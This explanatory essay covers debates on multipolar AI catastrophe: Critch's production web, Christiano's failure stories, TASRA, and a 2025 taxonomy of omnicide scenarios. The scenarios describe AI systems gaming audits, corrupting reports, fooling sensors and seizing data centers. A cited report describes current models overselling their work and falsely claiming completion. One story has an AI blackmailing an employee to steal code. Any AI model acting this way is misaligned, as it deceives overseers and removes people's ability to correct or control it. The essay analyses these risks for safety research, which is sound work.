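Critch argued that if a process is robust, some kind of control loop probably keeps it going. A control loop corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure to produce. Suppose a builder's human managers take two days to quote a price, while its rivals' software takes two minutes. The builder loses contracts, and can either buy the software or shrink as its rivals take over its customers. Either way, automated companies end up doing more of the building.

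The same pressure acts on management, engineering and banking, so the order in which they are automated has little effect on the result. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first, and also has a place to intervene. Critch wanted researchers to look beyond individual actors, such as a particular company or AI system, for loops of this kind, without imagining that the loop itself has goals.

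Critch found parts of this idea in earlier work. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and his rhetorical answer is the god Moloch rather than any real person or group. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about how a society can get stuck with bad arrangements. Critch also considered the growth of tightly coupled systems a RAAP, because one tight connection often requires others. For example, a factory that keeps no spare parts needs hourly deliveries, so its suppliers need live access to its production schedule, and a fault in the schedule can stop all of them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk is close to Critch's, but he thought they had paid too little attention to the loops that make such structures last.

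### Two explanations and two kinds of remedy

Critch gives an agent-focused and an agent-agnostic explanation of the same disaster. In the first, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant role and none primarily responsible. In the second, competitive pressure to produce led to processes that gradually excluded people from controlling the world and eventually from existing. He compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same human body in different ways.

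Critch quotes a story by Katja Grace that shows why the first explanation may not identify a single culprit. A businessman called Bob lets AI systems plan his strategy. His business thrives, and in return the systems' own strange values shape the distant future. This outcome required both that Bob misuse the technology and that the systems have bad goals. Grace considered it a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd special case.

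Under the agent-focused explanation, the remedy is to make sure that every agent strongly prefers that people survive and keep their place in the world. Under the agent-agnostic explanation, it is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch considered both remedies valuable and arguably necessary. He left the second vague, and admitted that researchers had yet to work out what level of pressure is tolerable in a given industry, or what its members would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

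This is why he called the avoidance of dangerous RAAPs a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules so that people who pursue their own interests produce a desired result. In the fishery described earlier, each owner gains $700 by taking an extra ton of fish, so any fee above that amount would make him stop. The fee works on all ten owners without changing what any of them wants, and it would still work if they sold their boats to ten strangers. Like the process it is meant to prevent, a good rule can work the same way regardless of who is involved. It is harder to find someone with the authority to collect the fee, and no one has that authority over every company and country in Critch's stories.

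Critch connected this with the sociological idea of a field, a social setting in which surrounding processes explain people's motives and behavior better than freedom or chance does. He wrote that "mechanisms cause fields, and fields cause RAAPs."

Some RAAPs protect society. Critch's example is a 2019 proposal by Clark and Hadfield for a market in regulation, in which competition to find ways to regulate AI would help regulators keep pace with developers. If it worked, one regulator's failure would matter less because others would be trying to do better. He also admired the highly reliable organizations that ARCHES mentions, because their staff maintain many helpful control loops. He reported Russell's view that a society's technology will remain good for people only if the whole society learns what they value, so a RAAP might be part of the solution.

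### How much the stories can establish

A reader who finds both Stories 1a and 1b believable has reason to think that the order of automation does not matter. But Critch chose how both stories end, whereas a researcher who changes one number in a computer model can get a result she did not expect.

Critch also chose which details to vary, and in every version of the production web, competition is strong, people receive cheap or free goods until it is too late, and governments fail to act together. He doesn't include a version in which the largest economies agree on rules early and keep to them, though his own examples give some reason to want one. He describes a race among AI companies to lower their safety standards as a RAAP, since any company that keeps its standards falls behind, and the stories follow only this kind of race. But he then cites later policy research that found precedents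 for races to the top and to the middle, and predicted that competition would work differently from one industry to another.

Criticism from readers can expose some of these choices. A week after Critch's essay, Christiano published his own scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), and described such stories as something a community gradually improves. He listed ways to vary his story and wanted to keep examining the parts that did not make sense. He also said it resembled Critch's in many ways, but this is weak evidence that either story is right, because researchers in the same community had been discussing and refining such stories together.

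The alignment researcher Jonathan Uesato asked Critch for a study of a single RAAP rather than another story. The study would cover the RAAP's causes, the evidence that it exists and how it contributes to different dangers. Uesato also suggested looking beyond competition, for instance at the general drift toward goals that are easy to measure, such as profit. Critch's essay contains no such study. For evidence of competitive pressure, it relies mainly on readers recognizing it from ordinary markets.

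### Do companies always choose the most efficient option?

LessWrong users later reviewed the forum's posts from 2021. *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* (2023) reprints a review by Adam Shimi, who called Critch's essay one of the most important ever written about how AI could lead to disaster. He valued it for showing that catastrophe can happen without one agent taking over the world, and he had everyone he mentored in alignment study it. Another reviewer replied that the biggest dangers come from agents, and that the essay draws attention away from them.

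Shimi's own complaint was that almost all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy can make the most efficient change and always does, as when every company automates its managers or automated banks replace slow ones. In reality, he pointed out, a big company can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to a change. He expected that Critch could deal with most of these factors by developing the scenarios further.

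Some of these factors would only delay the outcome. Suppose that a fifth of the remaining human-run companies automate each year. After ten years, about 11 percent are left. If only a twentieth automate each year, reaching the same point takes about 44 years. Human-run companies eventually disappear in both cases, but the slower rate gives governments about 34 more years to respond. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to expect delay. It argues that AI has its effects only after people turn technical advances into applications and those applications spread through the economy, and that each stage has its own speed limits. This argument most weakens version 1d, in which almost every major company does business with a new kind of organization within 150 days.

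Other companies might never automate, such as restaurants whose diners insist on human waiters, but this would not necessarily prevent the disaster. The production web needs only a group of companies that can supply one another, not the whole economy. Human control of something the group could not do without would matter much more. Critch includes utilities among the first industries to join the web, yet an electricity company is often a regulated local monopoly, which loses few customers by being slow. People who still ran the power grid could cut off an automated factory, at least until the factory had its own power station.

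## Would well-aligned AI systems still fail together?

Critch meant the production web to show that loyal AI systems could still cause a disaster. In the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the management assistants and DAOs in his stories were not aligned with their own users. She thought the stories described the usual problem of a misaligned system, repeated many times. Critch asked for one decision in the stories that proved this, and offered to explain how a highly aligned system could have made it. Paul Christiano, who had already disputed Critch's ranking of research fields, sided with Kosoy.

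The answer affects what researchers should work on. If Kosoy and Christiano are right, solving single/single alignment would prevent the production web, but if Critch is right, engineers could solve it and humanity could still die out.

### The board and its automated chief executive

Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would maximize production. An aligned company would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and waste nothing, so efficiency does not distinguish it from the companies in the story. They must differ in what they do with the proceeds. People buy shares because they hope to live well, stay safe and provide for their children. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned company would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. Long before that, its automated chief executive would explain to the board where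 things were heading.

Critch replied by describing how those conversations might stop. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board's corrections keep it close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without meetings. The chief executive warns that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch considered this chief executive highly aligned, since it follows the board's instructions. He thought the failure lay in the bargaining between boards.

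Christiano would not call a system aligned if it keeps its board content while drifting further from what the board wants. He considered this a standard example of misalignment, and what he would expect if alignment research made no progress at all. He compared it to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check on him every day. The daily checks may be a nuisance, but the person taking your belongings is at fault. In his view, shareholders could die in the production web only if their companies knew of a better way to serve them and did not care.

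Another commenter gave Critch some support, noting that companies today are supposed to maximize the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting their shareholders. Someone can own shares in a factory that poisons her town, or in two rivals, one of which profits by destroying the other. A system that maximized the share price as instructed could harm every shareholder. By Christiano's standard this system would still be misaligned, because the shareholders wanted a high share price only as a means to a good life. But a board could give such an instruction without malice.

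A third commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of meeting. If one team can correct the AI chief executive in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and competition causes most of the harm because companies can't accept even that short a delay. If each correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system itself is the main problem. Neither Critch nor Christiano estimated how much time or effort a correction would take.

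### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a property that a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a quantity, because he thought researchers would find ways to increase alignment without ever making it perfect. He warned against rounding a number very close to 1 up to 1, because 1 to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero.

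Whether that calculation applies depends on how errors combine. If a company makes a million separate payments and loses a ten-thousandth of each, it loses a ten-thousandth of the total. If one sum passes through a million people and each keeps a ten-thousandth of what arrives, almost nothing is left. Critch's warning fits the second case, because each decision starts from the result of the last. But if the board restores full alignment after every thousand decisions, the level never falls below about 0.90. The boards in Critch's story give up their meetings, which matters so much because they lose the chance to make these corrections.

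Critch considered whether a nearly aligned system would correct itself and become more aligned over time. He doubted that this would work if the system started very far from alignment, or that it would work regardless of how other people and companies were bargaining.

Another commenter asked whether Critch had in mind a scenario where two AI systems each give 90 percent of their weight to human values and 10 percent to their own control of resources. In this scenario, each system has learned the best response to whatever the other does, and the only stable result is a ruthless competition that leaves the Earth uninhabitable.

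As an invented example, suppose there are a hundred such systems and human values stand at 100 points. Any system can seize resources, which gives it 10 points of control but lowers human values by 1 point. Each system weights control at 0.1 and human values at 0.9, so it gains 0.1 × 10 = 1, loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and goes ahead. When all hundred do this, human values fall to zero. Each system then scores 1, although it would have scored 90 if they had all held back.

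In this example, better alignment of each system would prevent the disaster, because seizing resources is no longer worthwhile once the weight on control drops below about 9 percent. But the required level of alignment rises with the number of systems, because each one then does a smaller part of the damage. With a thousand systems, the weight on control must be below about 1 percent. With a million, even systems that give 0.9999 of their weight to human values would seize the resources, provided each still gained 10 points from doing so. This supports Critch's warning better than the millionth-power argument does, because it does not require errors to multiply.

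Christiano agreed that alignment comes in degrees, and thought it was too messy to measure even on a single scale. He still held that the production web is dangerous exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned.

### Could loyal systems make the bargain themselves?

In the example above, every system would prefer that they all agree to hold back. One commenter asked why automated chief executives would not realize this and propose a scheme to their boards, then to other companies. In the fishery described earlier, a perfectly loyal system may still take the extra ton of fish because its owner gains by it, but it would also tell him that he would be better off with a quota for all ten boats.

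Kosoy restated Critch's argument to take this into account. Aligning a system more closely makes it somewhat less capable. Under competition, systems that cannot cooperate must become less and less aligned or go out of business, while those that can cooperate will agree to stay aligned. Since those agreements are also profitable, companies would want cooperative systems if researchers knew how to build them. Kosoy saw merit in this argument but thought it had a weak point, because people with loyal but uncooperative AI could ask it to design cooperative AI. The uncooperative systems would even have a reason to change themselves if they saw a small chance that others would do the same.

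This reply assumes that the systems reach an agreement in time. They also need a way to detect cheating, since in the example each system still gains by seizing resources while the rest hold back. Christiano accepted that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining, but he thought coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people, so he still preferred to improve existing institutions. Critch thought technical work could improve those institutions too. His example was smart contracts, self-enforcing agreements that run on blockchains, which he said were already changing how people cooperate.

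### How fast would careless companies win?

Critch's underlying worry was that companies that seek only to acquire more resources tend to beat companies that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought the companies seeking only resources would win "very, very slowly". He wrote that if the average owner saves 99 percent, an owner who saves 95 percent and spends the rest on human needs will lose about half of their share of the economy by the time it has grown 10,000-fold.

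He did not show his working, and the answer depends on what the percentages refer to. If they refer to income, and the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, then your wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and your share falls to 69% of what it was.

If the percentages refer to all of an owner's wealth, you spend 5 percent of yours each period while others spend 1 percent, so your share is multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, every period. An economy that doubles each period grows 10,000-fold in 13.3 periods, which leaves you with about 58 percent of your original share (using the unrounded factor). Both results are slightly better for Christiano's argument than "about half". The table adds two cases that are worse for it.

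| Why your wealth grows more slowly than average | Your wealth after the economy grows 10,000-fold | Your share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| You save 95% of income, others 99% | 6,900 times larger | 0.69 |
| You keep 95% of all wealth each period, others 99%; the economy doubles each period | 5,800 times larger | 0.58 |
| The same, but the economy grows 10% each period | 190 times larger | 0.02 |
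| Your growth rate is half the average, for any reason | 100 times larger | 0.01 |

Christiano's argument therefore holds only if spending on people is small compared with growth. He thought it would be, since keeping everyone safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of such a rich economy. The argument also assumes that careful owners earn the same return on their investments as careless ones. Critch disputed this. He agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a large advantage early on. In his story, the careful company loses because its meetings slow it down, so the story fits the last row of the table better than the first two.

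Even in the last row, you end up a hundred times richer. A falling share is deadly only if others can take or destroy what you need. Christiano accepted that this could happen through war or insecure property rights, and wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange. He also pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than this competition would move the other way. Countries with low taxes might gradually outcompete the others, but he expected that to be even slower.

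"Slowly" here is measured by economic growth, not years. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 310 years to grow 10,000-fold, while one that doubles every year takes about 13.

### Great powers with honest advisers

Even if companies can't agree among themselves, governments might force them to. The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments with honest AI advisers would. He put the economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at over $40 trillion and China's at over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. AI systems aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination would warn the leaders that they and everyone in their countries were going to die.

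Shulman thought the leading governments were few enough to strike a bargain, and far enough ahead of smaller rivals to keep their lead despite a large loss of efficiency. He expected them to treat the danger like nuclear war, which threatens the leaders themselves, rather than like climate change, where action depends more on concern for strangers. Inside each country, loyal advisers would help detect and suppress any company whose products tried to overthrow the government. He concluded that reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk.

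This most directly answers the version of the production web in which countries relax their rules to attract automated companies. Shulman allowed that this answer could fail if AI let tiny firms or countries match the great powers before the great powers could prevent it. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, but probably would not. Critch was less confident and replied with his own odds of a race to give up control.

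Another commenter changed the flash war story so that nobody is reckless or disloyal. Leaders hand military decisions to AI systems because they wrongly believe the systems are very good at making them. The systems promise instant retaliation, tell their leaders about it and sincerely persuade them that this is the best strategy. Then something triggers the promised retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

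Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand over so much control to such incompetent systems. An AI system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast that the arrangement might end in disaster. The commenter answered that leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and assume it was good at this one, especially if competition left them little time to check. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war had started, leaders might also fear that taking back control would make them lose.

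This exposes an assumption in Shulman's case, that advisers' forecasts will be accurate as well as honest. A company can check thousands of sales forecasts against what customers bought, but a government has no such record for forecasts about nuclear war between AI-run armies. The commenter suggested that leaders might be able to judge their systems' competence only if research on cooperation had already produced good ways to test it. Shulman's solution would then depend on Critch's research program.

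### Subcultures and shared values

The leaders Shulman describes act because someone warns them of an approaching catastrophe. Critch then described a change too gradual to prompt them to negotiate. Two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture called A′ comes to care more about efficient business than about those values. Its automated companies make A more productive than B, and its opinions come to dominate A's public debate. When B starts to feel threatened, A's leaders can no longer restrain A′, so B lets a similar subculture grow. Power passes to people who care little about human survival, and eventually they lose control as well, even though the AI systems do what A′ wants throughout.

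The story answers Kosoy's original objection, because its AI systems are loyal to their users. But it also moves the fault from the relations between companies to the values of some of their owners. Christiano asked why A′ would win, since people who care about humanity can also invest for the future. If A′ gets ahead by using AI that its rivals consider unsafe, that is an ordinary alignment failure. If it gets ahead by saving more, its advantage is the small one he had already calculated.

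He offered Critch one more possibility, from the writer Wei Dai. Groups whose members share the same values may outcompete other groups because they waste less on bargaining, and AI could make this advantage more important. For example, a laboratory might restrict access to its research while it negotiates a price with a manufacturer. If both had the same goals, the laboratory would share the research immediately.

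Critch said an important part of what he meant was that the parts of each culture that handle production all pursue much the same simple goal, so they cooperate well with one another and together overwhelm the cultures they belong to. Each part is doing what its own culture asks, which is to work faster and keep up with the competition.

Christiano asked for one concrete example. Suppose the United States and China both have widget industries. Critch's argument seemed to require that the two industries cooperate better than the two countries do. The industries could share what they know about making widgets, but an American company that gave its knowledge to Chinese rivals would lose money, and competition would drive it out of business. Selling the knowledge for as much as possible would be more profitable, and the United States would also prefer it. The companies in the production web compete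 for their own profit, so they do not share values in Wei Dai's sense.

Critch's closest answer was that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. This can happen. Suppose that a steel monopoly supplies a robot monopoly, that the only cost either company has is what the robot maker pays for steel, and that buyers want no robots at $100 and one more for each dollar the price falls. If each company sets the price that maximizes its own profit, the steel for one robot costs $50, a robot costs $75, and the companies make $1,875 between them on 25 robots. If they agree that the steel will be supplied for free, the robot maker charges $50, sells 50 robots and makes $2,500 for the two companies to share.

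Two companies loyal to human owners could sign the same contract, so this example does not show why companies indifferent to people would have an advantage. Critch's remark that simple values are easier to express suggests a better reason. A contract can specify tons of steel, and either side can check the delivery. It is much harder to write a contract that requires a company to protect family life. If automated companies make thousands of deals a day, goals that are easy to write into contracts may gradually displace the others. This mechanism is plausible, but Critch did not give an example of it. He said he would address the main confusions in a new post, and the exchange ended there.

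### Christiano's own failure stories

Christiano did not think that advanced AI would be safe by default. His essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes a society that gets steadily better at achieving what it can measure while losing control of what it can't. The second part is about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* extends the first of these ideas. In its scenario, machine learning systems run factories, investments and armies that people no longer understand, so people judge them by results. Early warnings include a financial adviser that puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue, and drones in a war game that let the enemy take a city after corrupting the messages that would have revealed the loss.

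People respond sensibly by penalizing any system whose fraud later comes to light, auditing the auditors, and installing a hundred cameras where there used to be one. This works for years, but it trains the machines to make sure that nothing looks wrong. Some watchdog systems warn of danger, but people cannot tell true warnings from false ones and stop listening. In the end the machines seize the sensors and data centers, feed them data showing that everything is perfect forever, and kill or stop anyone who tries to intervene.

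The word "outer" in the title means that the systems keep pursuing roughly what their training rewarded, but that their training rewarded the wrong thing. When Critch asked which of the machines were misaligned, Christiano said they all were. None was trying to help people but prevented from doing so by how the group behaved. By that standard, his story has many actors but does not show well-aligned systems failing together.

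The two scenarios are otherwise similar. In both, people enjoy great prosperity until it is too late. At one stage in Christiano's story, the United States could still shut the machines down, but it would become militarily irrelevant unless China did the same. Rohin Shah concluded, and Critch agreed, that each story depends on both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that fixing either would make the story much less plausible.

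The two stories differ most in what happens to oversight. In Critch's story, boards could keep control of their companies by holding meetings, but they stop because meeting would put the companies at a competitive disadvantage. In Christiano's story, people keep checking their AI systems, but the checks stop working. A treaty to slow down could let Critch's boards keep control, whereas in Christiano's story it would only give people more time to solve the problem. Christiano still thought that time was valuable. His story covers about three years, and he considered a slower version much less frightening.

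Christiano did not consider the story his best guess. In it, he made alignment harder and society more competent than he expected, and he thought it quite likely that a real society would fall into fraud and quarrels much earlier. He later returned to how people lose track of what machines are doing. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he wrote that people who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it quite well, but that AI is likely to take over the work of understanding each new field and applying AI to it.

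### Where they part

Critch and Christiano disagree about how well companies will align their systems without outside help. Critch said he would want more new researchers to work on alignment if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want, but he did not expect them to stop. Christiano replied that the companies in Critch's story are trying to align their systems and failing, and that many customers would be happy with a system that only appears to do a good job. He also thought that early work on alignment was especially valuable, because a research field is hard to expand quickly once AI is advancing fast.

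Tasks whose results are hard to check would provide evidence on this. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes current systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This account is based on one researcher's experience rather than measurement, but it matches the behavior Christiano predicted, and the systems are ones that companies chose to sell. Critch's view would gain support if these faults became less common as customers noticed them, including on work that customers could not easily inspect.

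Christiano and Critch also disagree about how much a company's growth would slow if it kept serving people. Researchers could compare the growth of similar companies that give their AI systems more or less freedom to act without approval. A gap of a few percent would favor Christiano. If the stricter companies grew half as fast, the boards in Critch's scenario would have good reason to fear falling behind.

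A useful test of bargaining would give loyal AI systems to owners with conflicting interests and measure whether more capable systems reach and keep better agreements. If they do, Kosoy's proposal to leave the design of cooperation to AI systems looks reasonable. If they become better negotiators for their owners but the group does no better, Critch has a case for studying cooperation separately. Assessing Shulman's argument would instead require a record of how well AI systems forecast conflicts and whether leaders act on forecasts they dislike.

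Critch and Christiano disagreed less about practice than about theory. Critch wanted the next researcher like Christiano to study situations with many people and many AI systems, but he did not want Christiano himself to stop working on alignment. He agreed that better alignment and better cooperation would both help. Christiano thought alignment would be enough to prevent the production web but not every existential risk from AI. In a December 2021 interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), he guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy nearly all of its value. He still called alignment failure a minority of the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

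## Classifying risks by who is accountable: TASRA and the 2025 taxonomy of extinction scenarios

Critch and Christiano had argued over whether the machines or the competition between their owners would be at fault in the production web. Two years later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classified the ways AI could harm a whole society by who would be at fault. Its categories depend on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they meant to do it. Such harm can be damage to something a society shares, such as its financial system, or sufficiently widespread harm to individuals.

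Critch and Russell published the paper in June 2023, shortly after the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng had called for more concrete accounts of how AI could go wrong. In a forum post that year, also titled *TASRA*, Critch described the paper as partly a response to them. He wrote that many of the ideas would not be new to the post's readers, but he hoped the paper would persuade other people to look for risks with "logically exhaustive arguments". This approach is modeled on fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering.

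### Fault trees

Fault tree analysis came out of American missile and aerospace programs in the early 1960s. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes how the analyst starts with one undesired event, the top event, and works backward to its causes. Gates connect the causes. An AND gate requires all the causes below it to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one.

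Suppose the top event is that the lights go out in an operating theater. This happens if the mains supply and the backup both fail. The backup fails if the generator does not start or its fuel tank is empty. The smallest combinations of faults that cause the blackout, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are therefore mains and generator, or mains and tank. If on a given day the mains fails with probability 1/100, the generator fails to start with probability 1/50, and the tank is empty with probability 1/200, the two combinations have probabilities of 1/5,000 and 1/20,000, or about 1/4,000 together. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If a flood could cut the mains and disable the generator at the same time, the estimate would be far too low.

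A fault tree can also show why it is hard to prevent a multipolar failure by dealing with one company at a time. Suppose an automated economy can sustain itself once it includes one automated steel company and one automated robot company, and ten companies of each kind might automate. Each of the 100 possible pairs is a minimal cut set. Closing one steel company removes ten pairs and leaves 90. To prevent the top event, someone has to stop all ten steel companies or all ten robot companies.

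### Five questions and six types

Critch and Russell's own tree is simpler than an engineer's. It has no gates or probabilities, only a chain of yes-or-no questions to ask about any case in which AI technology causes societal-scale harm:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the case is type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
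2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? If not, it is type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? If not, it is type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? If not, it is type 4, willful indifference.
5. Are they mainly acting for a state? If not, it is type 5, criminal weaponization. If they are, it is type 6, state weaponization.

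ARCHES also classified risks first by whether a single team had primary responsibility, but it covered only systems that humanity could neither stop nor survive. TASRA covers harms ranging from unfair hiring to extinction.

The story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism" illustrates diffusion of responsibility. Scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public data, and employers use it to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm and arrest more of the unemployed, which raises the risk of arrest it predicts for them. Critch and Russell also place the production web in this category. They cite fossil fuels, which are now very hard to shut down or even regulate, as evidence that people can lose control of an industry they built. But that industry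 has human owners who lobby for it, so it is better evidence that societies can become dependent on an industry than that an economy could run without people.

The Indulging Advice Bot has a larger effect than its creators expected. After a successful trial, they put a free chatbot for people under stress online, and over half of all adults in their twenties become regular users. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing the stress, and because whole groups of friends hear the same advice, they drop out of college and quit their jobs together. The trial missed this effect because it had not recruited groups of friends. Critch and Russell propose making systems sensitive to how many copies of them are running, since a million copies that each send someone to Central Park for lunch would ruin the park, even though the advice is harmless from a single copy.

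The Corrupt Mediator is a story about the "worse than expected" type of risk. Neighboring governments use a company's software to help negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to maximize how much people use it, so it settles small disputes, which relieves the staff involved, but makes the overall agreements more and more complicated. Eventually the governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it, trade declines and wars become more frequent. One partial remedy is to design an AI system that is uncertain what its user wants and has to learn this from the user's behavior. Deceiving the user would then make that behavior a less reliable guide for the system. This does not stop a system from changing what its user wants. Protecting society also involves at least four parties: the system, its creators, its users and everyone else.

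The story "Harmful A/B Testing" illustrates willful indifference. A company called X-corp uses an automated system to test versions of its product, and the system learns to attract users by getting them to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees object, but the product is profitable, and outside auditors find nothing because nobody can interpret the testing system. Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems whose decisions people can understand, and industry standards that companies cannot ignore.

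TASRA includes no stories about weaponization because it is easy to imagine. A criminal could load a delivery drone with explosives, for example. One defense is to scramble a program's code so that people can run it but cannot remove its safety checks, although in 2023 the methods with a rigorous basis were too slow to be practical. States can build their own weapons, so for them TASRA suggests AI tools that help countries negotiate peace or share control of powerful systems, though it calls this a long shot. It also notes that even with a good mediator, two countries with different beliefs may both like a deal that is bad for one of them, just as both sides of a bet expect to win.

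### Why diffusion of responsibility comes first

Every question after the first is about what "the creators" expect or intend. If five companies with different aims build five systems that do damage only in combination, those questions may have no answer. Critch and Russell put such cases first, as type 1, and describe that type as a hedge against gaps in the other five.

They contrast this with an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) uses a table with two rows, for systems that become dangerous before and after deployment. Its four columns give the source of the danger: people acting on purpose, people's mistakes, the system's environment, and changes the system makes to itself. If a hacker reverses a medical system's goal so that it tries to cause cancer, the case belongs under "on purpose" and "post-deployment". If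 a cosmic ray flips a crucial bit in the system's memory, the case belongs under "environment" and "post-deployment".

Critch and Russell call this table non-exhaustive because it assumes that the creators of a particular system share one intention. The criticism is fair, but Yampolskiy did write that groups of collaborating AI systems might be dangerous even if each was safe alone. He put this remark in the section on systems that change themselves after deployment. That section does not fit the 2010 flash crash, for instance, because ordinary trading programs can interact badly without rewriting their own code.

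Yampolskiy's table has a place for an AI system that turns on its makers, but TASRA has no separate type for this case. If a single group built the system, TASRA would class the case as type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what that group had expected. This is consistent with a classification by accountability, since a court can't punish a program, but it means that counting the cases in any one of the six types would not show how common rogue AI might be.

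The later *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) has collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies their causes with a scheme developed from Yampolskiy's. It attributes each risk to a human, an AI system or "Other", and 21 percent of the coded risks fall under "Other". Some of these arise from the interaction of people and machines, while others are there only because the original description was unclear. TASRA's type 1 is more informative than this leftover category because it contains only risks for which no unified group is primarily accountable. It also draws attention to risks from the interaction of several AI systems, which Slattery and colleagues found in only 7 percent of the frameworks.

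### Regulating algorithms like food

Critch and Russell derive three tasks from the type 1 stories. The first is to regulate algorithms and their interaction with people as governments regulate food and drugs. They compare the harm from algorithms to the harm from lead in food. No one notices the lead in a single meal, but it accumulates and damages mental health, and enough of this damage could weaken institutions that depend on healthy people. The Food and Drug Administration protects Americans from such dangers through testing and strict record-keeping. In 2023 the United States had no comparable agency for algorithms. The European Union and California had privacy laws, but Critch and Russell warned that unless such rules spread, they might only determine where harmful algorithms operate.

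The second task is to oversee what Critch and Russell call the algorithmic economy, the combined behavior of algorithms worldwide. Companies would report their use of computing and communications as they already report their use of money. Critch and Russell cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, to make companies report large AI projects, such as those using more than 1,000 AI chips. One or more institutions would combine the reports and look for harmful patterns that no company was responsible for preventing or could even see. They would also keep checking whether people could still shut down or redirect the algorithmic economy. Critch and Russell leave open whether the combined report should go to the public, governments, an international charity or a professional body.

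The third task is to create a technical discipline that can interpret such a report. It would draw on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Critch and Russell suggest starting with simple mathematical models of the settings where algorithms operate, and with standard diagrams like those software engineers use to show how a system's parts and users interact.

The second and third tasks matter more for multipolar failure than the first. A food inspector can find lead by testing one product, but in Self-Fulfilling Pessimism the harm comes from employers and police using the same predictions, so an inspector who examined only the algorithm might pass it. Reporting thresholds have a similar weakness. A threshold of 1,000 chips would cover one large project but miss 50 companies with 900 chips each, even if those companies traded mostly with one another.

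### The 2025 taxonomy of extinction scenarios

In July 2025 Critch published a second taxonomy, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. It covers only omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman want to answer people who hear warnings of extinction and ask "But how?" They worry that even people who find such scenarios plausible may feel strange raising them in public.

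Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether the omnicide resulted from an intent to kill. If not, they class it as unintentional. If so, they ask whether the intent belonged to states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. Several parties may intend to kill at once, so each scenario goes in the first of these categories that it matches. If a government and an AI system both planned a massacre, it would count as one by a state. The AI category therefore includes only cases in which no human intended to kill, so its size would understate how often AI systems intended to.

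In the unintentional story, robots become useful assistants, then friends, and in many places legal persons who can vote and hold office. They take over nearly all work and become the main customers as well as the main producers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and people have too little money or political power to prevent it. The robots kill the people who revolt, but most people die of starvation.

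Each intentional category also has a story. States give their drone armies fixed rules for retaliation, and a small border violation escalates into a world war. Robotics companies fight their own governments until one company releases a pathogen, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine. Terrorists who want humanity to end rehearse their attack in a simulated world until it works. A social media system bribes and frightens an employee into stealing the code of a more general AI. The two systems take power and later harvest living things, including people, as material for new machines.

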